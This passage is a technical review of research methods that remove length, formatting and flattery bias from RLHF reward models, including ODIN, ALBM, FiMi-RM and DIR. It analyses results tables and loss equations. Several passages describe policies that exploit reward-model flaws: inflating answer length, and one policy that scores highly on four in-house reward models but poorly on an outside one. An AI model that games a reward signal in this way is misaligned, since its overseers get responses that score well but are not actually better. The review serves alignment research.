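| Answer length on HH | 502 / 513 / 507 | 468 / 503 / 485 | 513 / 689 / 586 |
| Answer length on rm-static | 494 / 517 / 501 | 473 / 513 / 489 | 532 / 721 / 617 |

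PPO with the main expert gave shorter answers than ordinary PPO in all six comparisons. On HH, ordinary PPO made Alpaca's answers 176 characters longer, and PPO with the main expert made them 73 characters longer. Across the six comparisons, using the main expert reduced the growth in length by 51% to 70%. The largest reduction was about 100 characters, or fewer than twenty words. With the ordinary reward model, answers kept getting longer throughout training, while with the main expert their length levelled off after a slight rise.

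The correlation between reward and length also fell for every model, though the rank correlation dropped by 39% for BLOOMZ and only 8% for LLaMA. These coefficients appear to pool responses to different prompts, so they are only indirect evidence of how the main expert ranks two answers to the same question. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it. They also say they do not know whether the results would hold on datasets larger than the two they used.

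In one sample, the ordinary PPO policy was asked for morning stretches and described three in 1,024 characters, while the policy trained with the main expert described five in 921. In another, the prompt was about killing politicians. The ordinary policy objected and then invented further turns for both the user and itself, using 962 characters, while the other policy refused in 294. Some of the reduction in length may therefore come from answers that stop where they should, though two examples cannot show how much.

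### Did the answers get better?

Human annotators preferred the policy trained with the main expert to the ordinary PPO policy 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4 preferred it 59.6% of the time, and AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators, 61.4%. Model judges usually favour long answers, so their preference for the policy that wrote less makes the result more convincing.

The win rates over the starting model are lower, however, at 54.2% with human annotators, 56.4% with GPT-4 and 59.4% with AlpacaFarm. If the judges were consistent, ordinary PPO had made the model slightly worse, with an implied win rate of 47% or 48% over the starting model. The PPO policies of Singhal and colleagues all beat their starting models, on other datasets, so the ordinary PPO run here may have been a weak baseline. Chance could also explain part of the human result, since Shen and colleagues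 say they used only a limited number of samples for the human evaluation. Even with 200 comparisons, the standard error would be about 3.5 points.

The policy trained with the main expert has a higher average reward score than ordinary PPO in only 11 of 30 comparisons, although Shen and colleagues report that their approach achieves higher scores with shorter outputs. The comparisons cover three policies, two datasets and five reward models: ordinary and product-trained versions of both LLaMA and BLOOMZ, and a third-party model built on GPT-J. The LLaMA policy scores lower in all ten of its comparisons. On HH, for example, its score from the ordinary LLaMA reward model falls from 1.580 to 1.474. The GPT-J model gives ordinary PPO the higher score in all six of its comparisons.

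Lower scores do not prove that the answers are worse, because a reward model with a length bias gives lower scores to shorter text. This explanation should apply less to the product-trained reward models, but the product-trained LLaMA reward model also scores the LLaMA policy trained with the main expert below the ordinary PPO policy on HH (1.975 against 2.106).

A further experiment trained an Alpaca policy on the bias expert alone, with the following results on rm-static. Each reward model has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a column.

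| Policy | LLaMA | BLOOMZ | LLaMA, product | BLOOMZ, product | GPT-J | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.224 | 0.597 | 2.807 | 0.736 | 0.193 | 532 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 2.563 | 0.931 | 3.414 | 0.931 | 0.291 | 721 |
| PPO, main expert | 2.587 | 0.919 | 3.428 | 0.968 | 0.289 | 617 |
| PPO, bias expert | 2.848 | 1.260 | 3.845 | 1.232 | 0.152 | 713 |

Four of the five reward models give their highest score to the policy trained on the bias expert. Length can't explain this, because that policy's answers are slightly shorter than those of ordinary PPO. The bias expert must have rewarded something else that the other reward models also reward, and it may not be real quality. The GPT-J model, the only one from outside the project, scores these answers below even the starting model's, so the four in-house models may share a flaw that the policy exploited. On HH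 the scores are more mixed, but the product-trained LLaMA reward model again ranks the bias expert's policy first. The main expert evidently still rewards some of what the method was meant to confine to the bias expert.

### What the bias expert learned

The accuracy figures point the same way, but two rows of the table are almost certainly labeled "w/o" (without) where they should be labeled "with". An ordinary BLOOMZ reward model picks the chosen response in 66.94% of HH test pairs. The row labeled "w/o PoE" (product of experts) lists 67.11% for the main expert and 66.73% for the bias expert, and the row labeled "w/o Input Noise" lists 67.53% and 66.58%. Taken literally, these labels leave no row for the complete method, and a model trained without a product would have no bias expert to test. According to the accompanying text, the product and the noise also raise accuracy. If the labels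 should be "with", the complete method gains 0.59 points over ordinary training. HH has 8,550 test pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the gain could be chance.

The bias expert's 66.58% is more informative, because an expert that had learned only length should do about as well as always picking the longer response. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a paper on poisoned preference data, measured that rule at 58.9% on clean HH pairs, and the rule gets about 58% on rm-static. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that chosen responses in HH are longer by fewer than three words on average, so length is a weak signal there. The bias expert beats the rule by almost eight points and comes within one point of the main expert. The noise added to its input, which was supposed to disrupt the meaning, lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 points.

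A measurement in bits leads to the same conclusion. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much T5-base, a small language model, could learn about the labels of HH's helpfulness pairs from different parts of the input. The difference in length supplied 0.037 bits per pair, and the text supplied another 0.079 bits. For a label equally likely to go either way, 66.6% accuracy requires at least 0.08 bits, about twice what T5-base got from length. The 0.08 and 0.037 figures come from different selections of HH pairs, but the gap between them is wide.

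These results also cast doubt on the idea that a small network will rely only on simple cues. T5-base drew more from the text than from length. Two of the models that Oprea and Bâra tested on HH have only about 86 million parameters, less than a sixth the size of the bias expert, yet they reached 66% and 68% accuracy from text alone.

The experiment on model size complicates the picture. It gives the following accuracies for BLOOMZ:

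| Accuracy (%) by model size | 560M | 1.7B | 3B | 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main expert | 57.1 | 59.8 | 63.2 | 67.5 |
| Bias expert | 56.4 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 66.7 |

At 560 million parameters, the bias expert scores 56.4% in this table, ten points below its 66.58% in the other table. The sizes probably apply to both experts, since a 7B main expert would be unlikely to score as low as 57.1%. The 7.1B figures nearly match those in the other table, so the bias expert that scored 66.58% may also have been a 7.1B model. If so, the small bias expert may have learned little beyond length, but the reported accuracy gain comes from a design without the size gap that was supposed to separate the experts.

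Under either reading, the two experts are never more than 0.9 points apart. The bias expert also improves by ten points as it gets larger. Even the smallest model should be able to learn a rule as simple as "longer is better", so most of that improvement must come from other features of the text.

Such similar accuracies could arise without any separation of length from content. Suppose an ordinary reward model would learn the reward $r$, and joint training simply divides it:

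$$r_{\text{main}} = \lambda r, \qquad r_{\text{bias}} = (1-\lambda)\,r, \qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

The sum fits the labels exactly as well as $r$ does. Each expert ranks every pair the same way $r$ does, so each is as accurate as the ordinary reward model. Discarding the bias expert would shrink the reward but leave its length bias unchanged relative to everything else.

Shrinkage alone cannot explain these results, because shrinking a reward does not change its correlation with length, and the correlations fell. It also cannot easily explain the shorter answers. A smaller reward would normally have the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, but Shen and colleagues normalise the reward scores before PPO, which should undo most of the shrinkage. Most likely, the bias expert captured some of the length bonus, more of it for BLOOMZ than for LLaMA, along with a good deal of content.

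The effect of losing that content depends on which content it was. The main expert's rankings would be unaffected if the bias expert learned an equal share of everything, but if it learned mostly the easy parts, the main expert would give them too little weight when PPO uses it alone. HH contains easy cues that are relevant to quality. Adding a toxicity score to Oprea and Bâra's best text-only model raised accuracy from 72% to 78%, while adding length raised it to 75%. If part of the penalty for toxic answers ended up in the discarded bias expert, the main expert could have the same overall accuracy and still rank answers to unsafe prompts less well.

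A few simple checks would help to settle the matter: the correlation between the bias expert's own score and length, its accuracy on pairs of equal length, and the split into chosen-longer and rejected-longer accuracy that Zhao and colleagues use. Shen and colleagues report none of these. They also do not compare their method with a plain length penalty, so their experiments cannot show whether a second network does better than subtracting a fixed amount per token. (Other researchers later tested the method on Llama 3.1, a newer base model.)

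A bias expert that receives only the length cannot absorb any content directly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at what amounts to this design by another route. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as an implicit reward. Park and colleagues add a length term to the margin during training:

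$$\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big).$$

They derive the term from a length penalty, but it has the same form as a product with a frozen bias expert whose reward is $\alpha$ times the number of tokens. Only the policy is kept after training.

In their HH experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Runs with the length term and a low $\beta$ produced answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a high $\beta$, which keeps the model close to its starting point. At that matched length, the runs with the length term had an almost 20% higher win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose $\alpha$ and that the penalty per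 token is the same on every prompt, including those where a longer answer is better.

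## One network with a length head and a quality head

Park and colleagues measure length exactly but have to set its price by hand. Shen and colleagues let training set the price, but nothing in their loss ties the bias expert to length. *ODIN* has both a measured length and a learned price. Chen and colleagues gave one reward model two outputs, used the token count to supervise one of them, and dropped that output before reinforcement learning. (The name refers to the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom.)

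### How the loss separates the two heads

A reward model normally ends in a single linear layer, which turns the network's internal features for a prompt and response, a vector $f(x,y)$, into one number. ODIN has two such layers, or heads, on the same features: a quality head $r_Q = W_Q f(x,y)$ and a length head $r_L = W_L f(x,y)$. The ranking loss applies to their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}^{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w)+r_L(x,y_w)-r_Q(x,y_l)-r_L(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

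This is a product of two experts that share everything except the last layer. As with any two experts trained together on the product's loss alone, this leaves the split of the length bonus undetermined. A second loss settles where the bonus goes:

$$\mathcal{L}^{L} = \big|\rho(r_Q,\,\mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(r_L,\,\mathrm{len}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation with the token count over a training batch. The first term pushes the quality head's correlation towards zero, and the absolute value keeps that head from replacing a length bonus with a length penalty. The second term increases the length head's correlation. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so this loss doesn't determine how much each token adds to the reward. The ranking loss does, so nobody has to choose a penalty per token.

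The third loss, the orthogonality loss $\mathcal{L}^{O} = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, keeps the heads from using the same direction in the feature vector. Their outputs can still be correlated, because if the features have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance of the two outputs is $W_Q \Sigma W_L^{\top}$, which can be large even when $W_Q W_L^{\top}$ is zero. The orthogonality loss therefore supports the length loss but could not replace it.

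Setting $W_Q$ to zero would satisfy both penalties on the quality head. The length head would then have to predict the labels alone, and the head that survives training would give every response the same score. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues apply weight normalisation, which represents the direction of a weight vector separately from its size, to both heads. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{R} + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^{L}(x,y_w) + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^{L}(x,y_l) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^{O},$$

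and they set both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ to 1.

If ODIN's length loss worked perfectly on the differences within pairs, joint training would fix one of the two examples where a frozen length expert failed, but not the other. In the first example, raters rewarded both quality (1.61) and length (0.69), and the two were unrelated. The frozen expert left a length bonus of 0.30 in the main expert, while ODIN's ideal solution has 1.61 for quality in one head and 0.69 for length in the other. In the second example, raters ignored length, but the better response was longer in three pairs out of four. The frozen expert caused a length penalty of 0.69. ODIN's ideal solution has a slightly larger penalty, 0.80, because the quality head loses whatever part of quality can be predicted from length.

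### Zero correlation with a length preference left over

Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model based on Llama 2, and trained their reward models on 22,065 OpenAssistant pairs. The last row of the table can be calculated from the two rows above it and the share of test pairs in which the chosen response is longer, which is 66%.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN without orthogonality loss | ODIN |
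|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Chosen-longer accuracy | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Rejected-longer accuracy | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Pairs in which it prefers the longer response | 78% | 74% | 73% |

The correlation nearly disappears, and accuracy drops by less than one point. But the quality head still ranks most pairs incorrectly when the rejected response is longer, and it scores the longer response higher more often than the raters preferred it.

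These results are compatible because accuracy compares two responses to the same prompt, while the length loss measures correlation almost entirely across different prompts, with one term for the chosen responses in a batch and another for the rejected ones. The ranking loss does not change if both responses to a prompt gain or lose the same number of points. The quality head can therefore cancel its overall correlation with length by giving lower scores to every response on prompts that tend to attract long answers, while still giving longer responses a bonus within each prompt.

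A simple question might have responses of 100 and 200 tokens that score 1 and 2, while an essay prompt has responses of 300 and 400 tokens that score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score across the four responses is zero, but the longer response scores one point higher on both prompts. A policy under reinforcement learning chooses among responses to one prompt, so the length bonus within each prompt is what affects its training.

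A curved relationship between length and reward probably isn't the main reason the quality head still prefers longer responses, since two rank correlations also fell from 0.422 and 0.338 to below 0.01. Some of the remaining preference may be justified, because a reward model that rewards thoroughness will do well on pairs where the chosen response is longer and badly on other pairs, even if it ignores length itself. The correlation within each prompt, which Singhal and colleagues reported for their reward models, would be a better check on the quality head than the correlation pooled across prompts.

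### Policies compared at the same length

The stronger evidence for ODIN comes from the policies. Chen and colleagues trained them with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares the reward of each sampled response with that of the policy's own most likely response. GPT-4 rated the results against Vicuna-7B's answers to 300 open-ended prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The win score is

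$$50 + 100\cdot\frac{n_{\text{win}}-n_{\text{lose}}}{n},$$

so 50 means parity, and a policy that won every comparison would score 150.

The baselines paired the ordinary reward model with two common techniques: clipping, which keeps the reward within a fixed distance of zero, and a length penalty. For PPO, the team also searched over the learning rate, the KL penalty, the limit on the size of each policy update and the number of responses per round. With both algorithms, ODIN's best policies still had higher win scores at every average length from 210 tokens up (Vicuna-7B's own answers average 220). The baselines had the wider search, so the comparison, if anything, favors them.

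Each trick helped when well tuned, but a cap set too low stopped the policy from learning. The length penalty improved the balance of score and length less than ODIN did. Shen and colleagues did not make this comparison, which suggests that separating length during training can work better than subtracting it afterwards. The orthogonality loss also led to better policies, even though it reduced accuracy.

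Eight college students then compared ODIN's policies with length-penalty policies of similar average length. The five comparisons were at 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax and at 230 and 240 for PPO, each with 60 prompts and at least three ratings per prompt. The students preferred ODIN in all five, most clearly at 260 tokens. Their guidelines favored brevity and penalized repetition, so the result may not hold for raters without those guidelines. In one example, the prompt asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy corrects the sum in 18 tokens, while a PPO policy with a length penalty uses 69, mostly to repeat the correction and offer further help.

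### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

ODIN removes the reward for length on every prompt, even those that call for a long answer. Part of the apparent preference for length is also a preference for content. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide a response's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the response and does depend on length. They found that length affects model judges' verdicts through information mass.

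Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, therefore put some of the length reward back. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), has ODIN's two heads and a third, the prompt analyser $g$, which receives only the prompt. The final reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_L(x,y).$$

The formula resembles the learned mixin of Clark and colleagues, but ALBM keeps the whole sum after training. The weight $g(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the formula allows it to be negative where raters prefer short answers. In the earlier example, the longer response won 5/6 of pairs on requests for explanations and half of the pairs on other prompts. ALBM can represent this pattern exactly, with a length margin of 1.61 on those requests and zero on the rest.

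Training uses the ranking loss on this combined reward, ODIN's length and orthogonality losses, and a separate Bradley–Terry loss for each head. The separate losses train each head to predict the labels on its own. For the quality head, this conflicts with the length loss, because length helps predict the labels.

Bu and colleagues ran their main tests on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B. They compared ALBM with ODIN and with an ordinary reward model trained on length-balanced data, in which longer and shorter responses win equally often at each length difference. They report failure rates on "length-sensitive" pairs, where the chosen response is longer, and "length-neutral" pairs, where it is shorter. The table shows these failure rates converted to chosen-longer and rejected-longer accuracy.

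| | Ordinary | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Rank correlation with length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Chosen-longer accuracy | 80.6% | 55.7% | 54.9% | 69.5% |
| Rejected-longer accuracy | 35.8% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean answer length after PPO (198 before) | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Win rate over ordinary PPO policy, ties as half | – | 40% | 48.5% | 54.5% |

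Lamparth and colleagues note that ODIN and balanced data both doubled the failure rate on length-sensitive prompts, which they take as a sign that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. The accuracies alone can't establish that, because accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is longer can also drop when a model becomes less biased toward length.

How often each reward model scores the longer response higher is more informative. The ordinary model's figures imply that raters chose the longer response in about 59% of these pairs. ALBM scores it higher in about 60% and ODIN in about 48%, so ODIN overcorrects here, whereas on OpenAssistant it left some of the length preference in place. But matching the raters' overall rate does not prove that ALBM rewards length on the right prompts.

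Bu and colleagues also ran a test on SHP, a set of Reddit answers ranked by users' votes. They lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and used the difference in accuracy to measure how much the reward model relied on length. They did this for four forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Human ratings correlated with length more strongly in some forums than in others, and ALBM's reliance on length matched these differences more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's did. This is the best evidence that the prompt analyser works as intended, although the test covers only four forums and the human ratings show only a correlation.

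The gains in accuracy over ordinary training are less certain. On WebGPT the difference is one point, and with 2,000 test pairs each accuracy would have a standard error of about that size. ALBM was also more accurate than the ordinary reward model on rm-static, but less accurate on Stack and when built on Llama 3 8B or Vicuna-13B. It beat ODIN in all five settings. The extra head slows scoring by only 0.75%.

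With GPT-4o as judge, ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy and lost 28%, while writing shorter answers. Its advantage over ODIN comes entirely from prompts whose chosen response was the longer one, where ALBM's win rate was 55% and ODIN's was 43%. On the other prompts, both had 54%. This is the desired pattern, but GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers could add to it, since ALBM's answers were 22 tokens longer than ODIN's. The sample also looks small. Every percentage for the two groups is an even number, as it would be with 50 prompts in each, and 37 wins against 28 losses could easily be due to chance.

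ODIN assumes that length never deserves credit of its own, which invites the objection that length is sometimes wanted. ALBM addresses this by assuming that raters ought to get whatever they tend to prefer on each type of prompt. If raters favour long legal answers because length looks authoritative, the prompt analyser will learn to reward length there as well. The length reward also has no target length, so on such prompts the policy can keep raising its reward by writing more.

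### Scoring one response under two prompts

Some users state how long the answer should be. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that ordinary reward models could not use such instructions. Given two rewrites of the same answer, only one of which met the word limit in the prompt, the models picked the right one 49% to 53% of the time. They were still sensitive to length in general. One Llama 3.1 model was correct on 88% of pairs whose chosen response was longer by at least 100, and on 18% of pairs whose chosen response was shorter by at least 100.

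One remedy is to add a word limit to the prompt and swap the labels when only the rejected response meets it. Reward models trained on such data quickly learned the limits but generally did not get better at judging content. One policy trained this way averaged fewer than seven words when prompts asked for some number of "words or less", and it almost never won a comparison.

Cai and colleagues instead keep the response fixed and change the prompt. Let $x^-$ be the prompt with an added limit that the chosen response breaks, and $x^+$ the prompt with a limit that the rejected response meets. Their response-conditioned Bradley–Terry loss is

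$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x^-,y_w)\big)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x^+,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

For example, a chosen response of 180 words should score higher under the original prompt than under the same prompt with a 100-word limit. A rejected response of 90 words should score higher with that limit than without it. Cai and colleagues create these comparisons without another language model and train on them together with the original preference pairs.

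Both kinds of comparison are necessary. In the first kind, the prompt with a limit always loses, so a network trained only on these comparisons can learn to give a lower score to any prompt that contains a limit. Training only on the second kind can teach it to give such prompts a higher score. In the ablations, dropping either kind left accuracy on content close to that of ordinary training and accuracy on word limits below chance.

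It is less obvious why this should reduce length bias on ordinary prompts. Suppose the reward contains a fixed bonus of $k$ points per token. Both sides of each new comparison have the same response, so the bonus cancels and the new loss doesn't lower $k$. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning about length explicitly displaces the implicit bias. Alternatively, the new comparisons may make the network use the prompt more. Cai and colleagues' ordinary reward models barely used it, and still preferred the same response 85% to 90% of the time when a random prompt replaced the real one.

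The reported gains are large, whatever the mechanism. To test judgments of content, GPT-4o rewrote each evaluation pair twice, making the better answer longer in one version and shorter in the other, so a model that always picks the longer answer scores 50%. Volunteers who checked a sample agreed with 90.5% of the labels. Across six base models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and the response-conditioned models 70% to 73%. The response-conditioned models also chose the response that met the word limit 85% to 93% of the time.

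PPO policies improved too. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the response-conditioned version led to answers that averaged 277 words and beat the starting model's 49% of the time, compared with 336 words and 45% for ODIN and 597 words and 40% for ordinary training. Ties do not count as wins, so a policy can win less than half the time without being worse than the starting model. The judge's instructions also listed conciseness as a criterion, which favours any method that shortens answers.

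The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and it teaches the reward model only about length limits that a user states explicitly. A request to explain a tax rule and its exceptions contains no word count, so the new comparisons give no direct guidance on how long that answer should be. The reward model still has to infer the length from the kind of question, as ALBM's prompt analyser is meant to do.

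## Splits that handle curved length effects, formatting and unnamed cues

ODIN and ALBM push a Pearson correlation with length towards zero, but this can leave curved length effects in place. Suppose five equally good answers have the lengths below, and a reward model adds one point to any answer of at least 100 tokens. The last row shows what remains after subtracting the best-fitting straight line, which rises by 0.004 points per token.

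| Length in tokens | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After subtracting the line | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The scores in the last row have zero correlation with length, yet length still determines every one of them. Best-of-N would always pick the 100-token answer. The correction also penalizes length above 100 tokens, where the original reward did not depend on it.

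### Fitting the length curve before removing it

Zhao and colleagues designed their method, FiMi-RM, for curved effects like this one. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model $r$, length bias included.
2. Train a small network $f$ that receives only a response's token count and learns to predict $r$.
3. Train the two in turn, switching every eight steps. The reward model minimises its Bradley–Terry loss plus $|\rho(r, f(\mathrm{len}))|$, while $f$ keeps trying to raise that same correlation.

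The Pearson correlation $\rho$ is still used, but it now compares the reward with the output of $f$, which can follow a curve. Among all possible curves, the one that correlates best with the reward gives the average reward at each length. If $f$ always matched this best curve, a correlation of zero would mean that the average reward is the same at every length. The last row of the table would fail this test, because $f$ could reproduce it exactly and reach a correlation of 1. A single fixed curve would not be enough, because the reward model could stop following that curve and learn another.

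After 200 steps of the second stage, the fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token large enough to cancel the steep part would heavily penalize long answers, while one small enough for the flat part would leave most of the early rise in place. The curve comes from rm-static and covers answers of up to about 300 tokens, so the bend may come at a different length in other data.

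Some of the early rise may reflect a real difference in quality, because a twenty-token answer is often incomplete. The fitting network does not take the text as input, so it cannot separate this difference from bias, and the third stage removes both.

Like ODIN, FiMi-RM measures correlation across a whole batch, so the reward model can still prefer the longer of two responses to the same prompt. But FiMi-RM narrowed the accuracy gap between pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where the rejected response is longer, so it removed at least some of that preference.

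### Removing a label instead of a number

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. It is zero only when the two are fully independent, so it covers curves and any other kind of dependence. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

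$$I(\text{preference};\,x,y_1,y_2)\;-\;\lambda\, I(\text{preference};\,b),$$

where "preference" is the reward model's prediction and $b$ is a label for the unwanted cue. Nobody can compute either term exactly for a large network, so Li and colleagues replace each with a bound.

The first term needs a lower bound on the information, so that raising the bound raises the guaranteed minimum. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant, so this half of the method is normal reward model training.

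The second term needs an upper bound. The reward model computes its scores from its last hidden states, so the scores can't reveal more about the cue than the hidden states do. DIR trains a two-layer classifier $q$ to guess the label from $\Delta h$, the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. It then estimates the information from a batch of $B$ pairs as

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\Big[\log q(b_i\mid \Delta h_i)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j\mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

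The first part is the log-probability that the classifier gives to a pair's true label, and the second is the average it gives to labels taken from the whole batch. If the hidden states reveal nothing, the true label fits no better than the others and the estimate is zero. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier is right 80% of the time with matching confidence, the estimate is 0.42, while the true information is 0.19. The bound holds only if the classifier is accurate, so DIR updates it before each update of the reward model. (As printed, the loss has the wrong sign and would reward the network for encoding the cue. The surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

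A classifier would struggle to recover exact token counts from a hidden state, so for length, Li and colleagues only label whether the chosen response is longer or shorter than the rejected one. This also keeps the comparison within a single prompt, which ODIN and FiMi-RM do not.

Mutual information captures every kind of dependence on the simpler label $b$, but $b$ records only which answer is longer and leaves out most of the information about length. Suppose three equally good answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0. Among the three possible pairs, the longer answer wins once by a point, loses once by a point and ties once. Knowing which answer is longer doesn't help predict the margin, so the scores could keep this dependence on length without revealing $b$.

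Complete success would also overcorrect when longer responses tend to be better. If $\Delta h$ contained no information about the label, margins would have the same distribution whether the chosen response was longer or shorter, and the two accuracies would be equal. In the earlier example, raters ignore length and pick the better response in 5/6 of pairs, and the better response is longer in 3/4 of them. A judge that scored only quality would agree with the raters in 94% of pairs where the chosen response is longer and 62.5% where it is shorter. Making these accuracies equal would require penalizing length. The weight $\lambda$ therefore has to be too small to equalize them, and in the reported length experiment the correlation on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468.

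A label can describe cues that have no natural numerical measure. The main test of this uses sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user. Li and colleagues put the sentence "Yes, you are right." in front of some responses in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. In one condition, the sentence appeared in 80% of the pairs, and they varied how often it preceded the chosen response. They then measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on the same pairs with the sentence added to the rejected responses. One baseline, InfoRM, is an earlier reward model that compresses its internal representation without specifying any bias.

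| Accuracy (%), clean → sentence on rejected responses | On chosen 30% | On chosen 50% | On chosen 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 82.3 → 90.7 | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.4 → 79.7 |
| InfoRM | 89.5 → 91.9 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.4 → 84.0 |
| DIR | 88.0 → 92.2 | 86.2 → 90.3 | 87.2 → 86.2 |

The right-hand column matters most because the training data there favored flattery. The ordinary reward model lost 6.7 points, while DIR lost only 1.0. DIR had the highest accuracy on the altered pairs in eight of the nine combinations of settings.

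But a reward model can be highly accurate on those pairs without being neutral. In the left-hand column, flattery was associated with rejected responses in the training data, so a reward model that still penalises flattery does better on the altered test. A neutral one would score the same on both versions. DIR gained about four points in the first two columns, which suggests that it penalised the sentence, while InfoRM's accuracy changed less in both. Penalising an out-of-place "Yes, you are right." may be reasonable, but it means the reward still depends on that sentence.

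DIR can handle several cues by adding a classifier for each. When Li and colleagues added a length classifier, accuracy on the altered pairs fell from 86.2% to 85.1% in the right-hand condition, and from 88.6% to 84.4% when the sentence was in 40% of the pairs. Both accuracies were still higher than with ordinary training.

### Counting bold words and list items

Formatting can be counted, so *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reuses ODIN's two heads and length loss but replaces the token count with the number of bold words or list items. The paper describes the head that learns to follow the formatting as the one to keep, which must be a mistake.

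Rare formatting is a problem for this loss. In some preference datasets, fewer than 2% of responses contain bold text, so many batches have none and the correlation is undefined. When a batch has a single bold response, the correlation depends only on how far that response's score is from the batch average, and the loss pulls the score towards the average regardless of the answer's quality.

Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by whether they contained the pattern, and skipped the correlation loss for batches without it. To measure the bias, they removed a pattern from responses that contained it and counted how often the reward model preferred the formatted version. A neutral model would prefer it half the time. They measured quality on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, after dropping pairs in which only one response had the formatting.

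| | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Bold head, unsorted | 56.0% | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Bold head, sorted | 54.5% | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Bold and list, sorted | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Removing the bold bias lowered scores by between 4 and 14 points in every category without sorting, but by almost nothing with it. Lists are about twenty times as common as bold text in the data, and removing the list bias at the same strength barely lowered scores even without sorting. This fits the explanation that the drop occurred because bold text is rare.

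The test covers only the features that the loss counts, which leaves out headings, tables and emojis. Zhang and colleagues also used the corrected reward model to rank existing chatbots. On the AlpacaEval prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth.

### Dividing the internal representation

The methods so far leave the network's internal features undivided and try to control what they contain. Two other methods split the features into a part to keep and a part to discard, and compute the reward only from the part they keep.

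Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study when such a division is possible. They assume that hidden factors $Z$ generate each text and that the factors can be recovered from the text. Given a label $S$ for the unwanted cue, they define the factors to keep, $Z_C$, as the largest set that is independent of $S$. They prove in their first theorem that the data determine $Z_C$, up to a reversible recoding, if $S$ takes at least two values and has a rich enough effect on the remaining factors, which roughly means that the probability of any event involving those factors must change with $S$.

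This definition works better for an inserted phrase than for length. If thoroughness makes answers longer, it is not independent of length, so it falls outside $Z_C$ and the method discards it. Ng and colleagues did not test length.

The second theorem doesn't require a label for the cue. It uses several human labellers and assumes that each one's reward is a linear function of some subset of the factors. If the labellers vary enough, the data determine the factors that all of them share. These are the right factors to keep only if every labeller cares about everything that matters and no unwanted factor sways all of them. For example, if every labeller preferred long answers, the method could not distinguish that preference from a real value.

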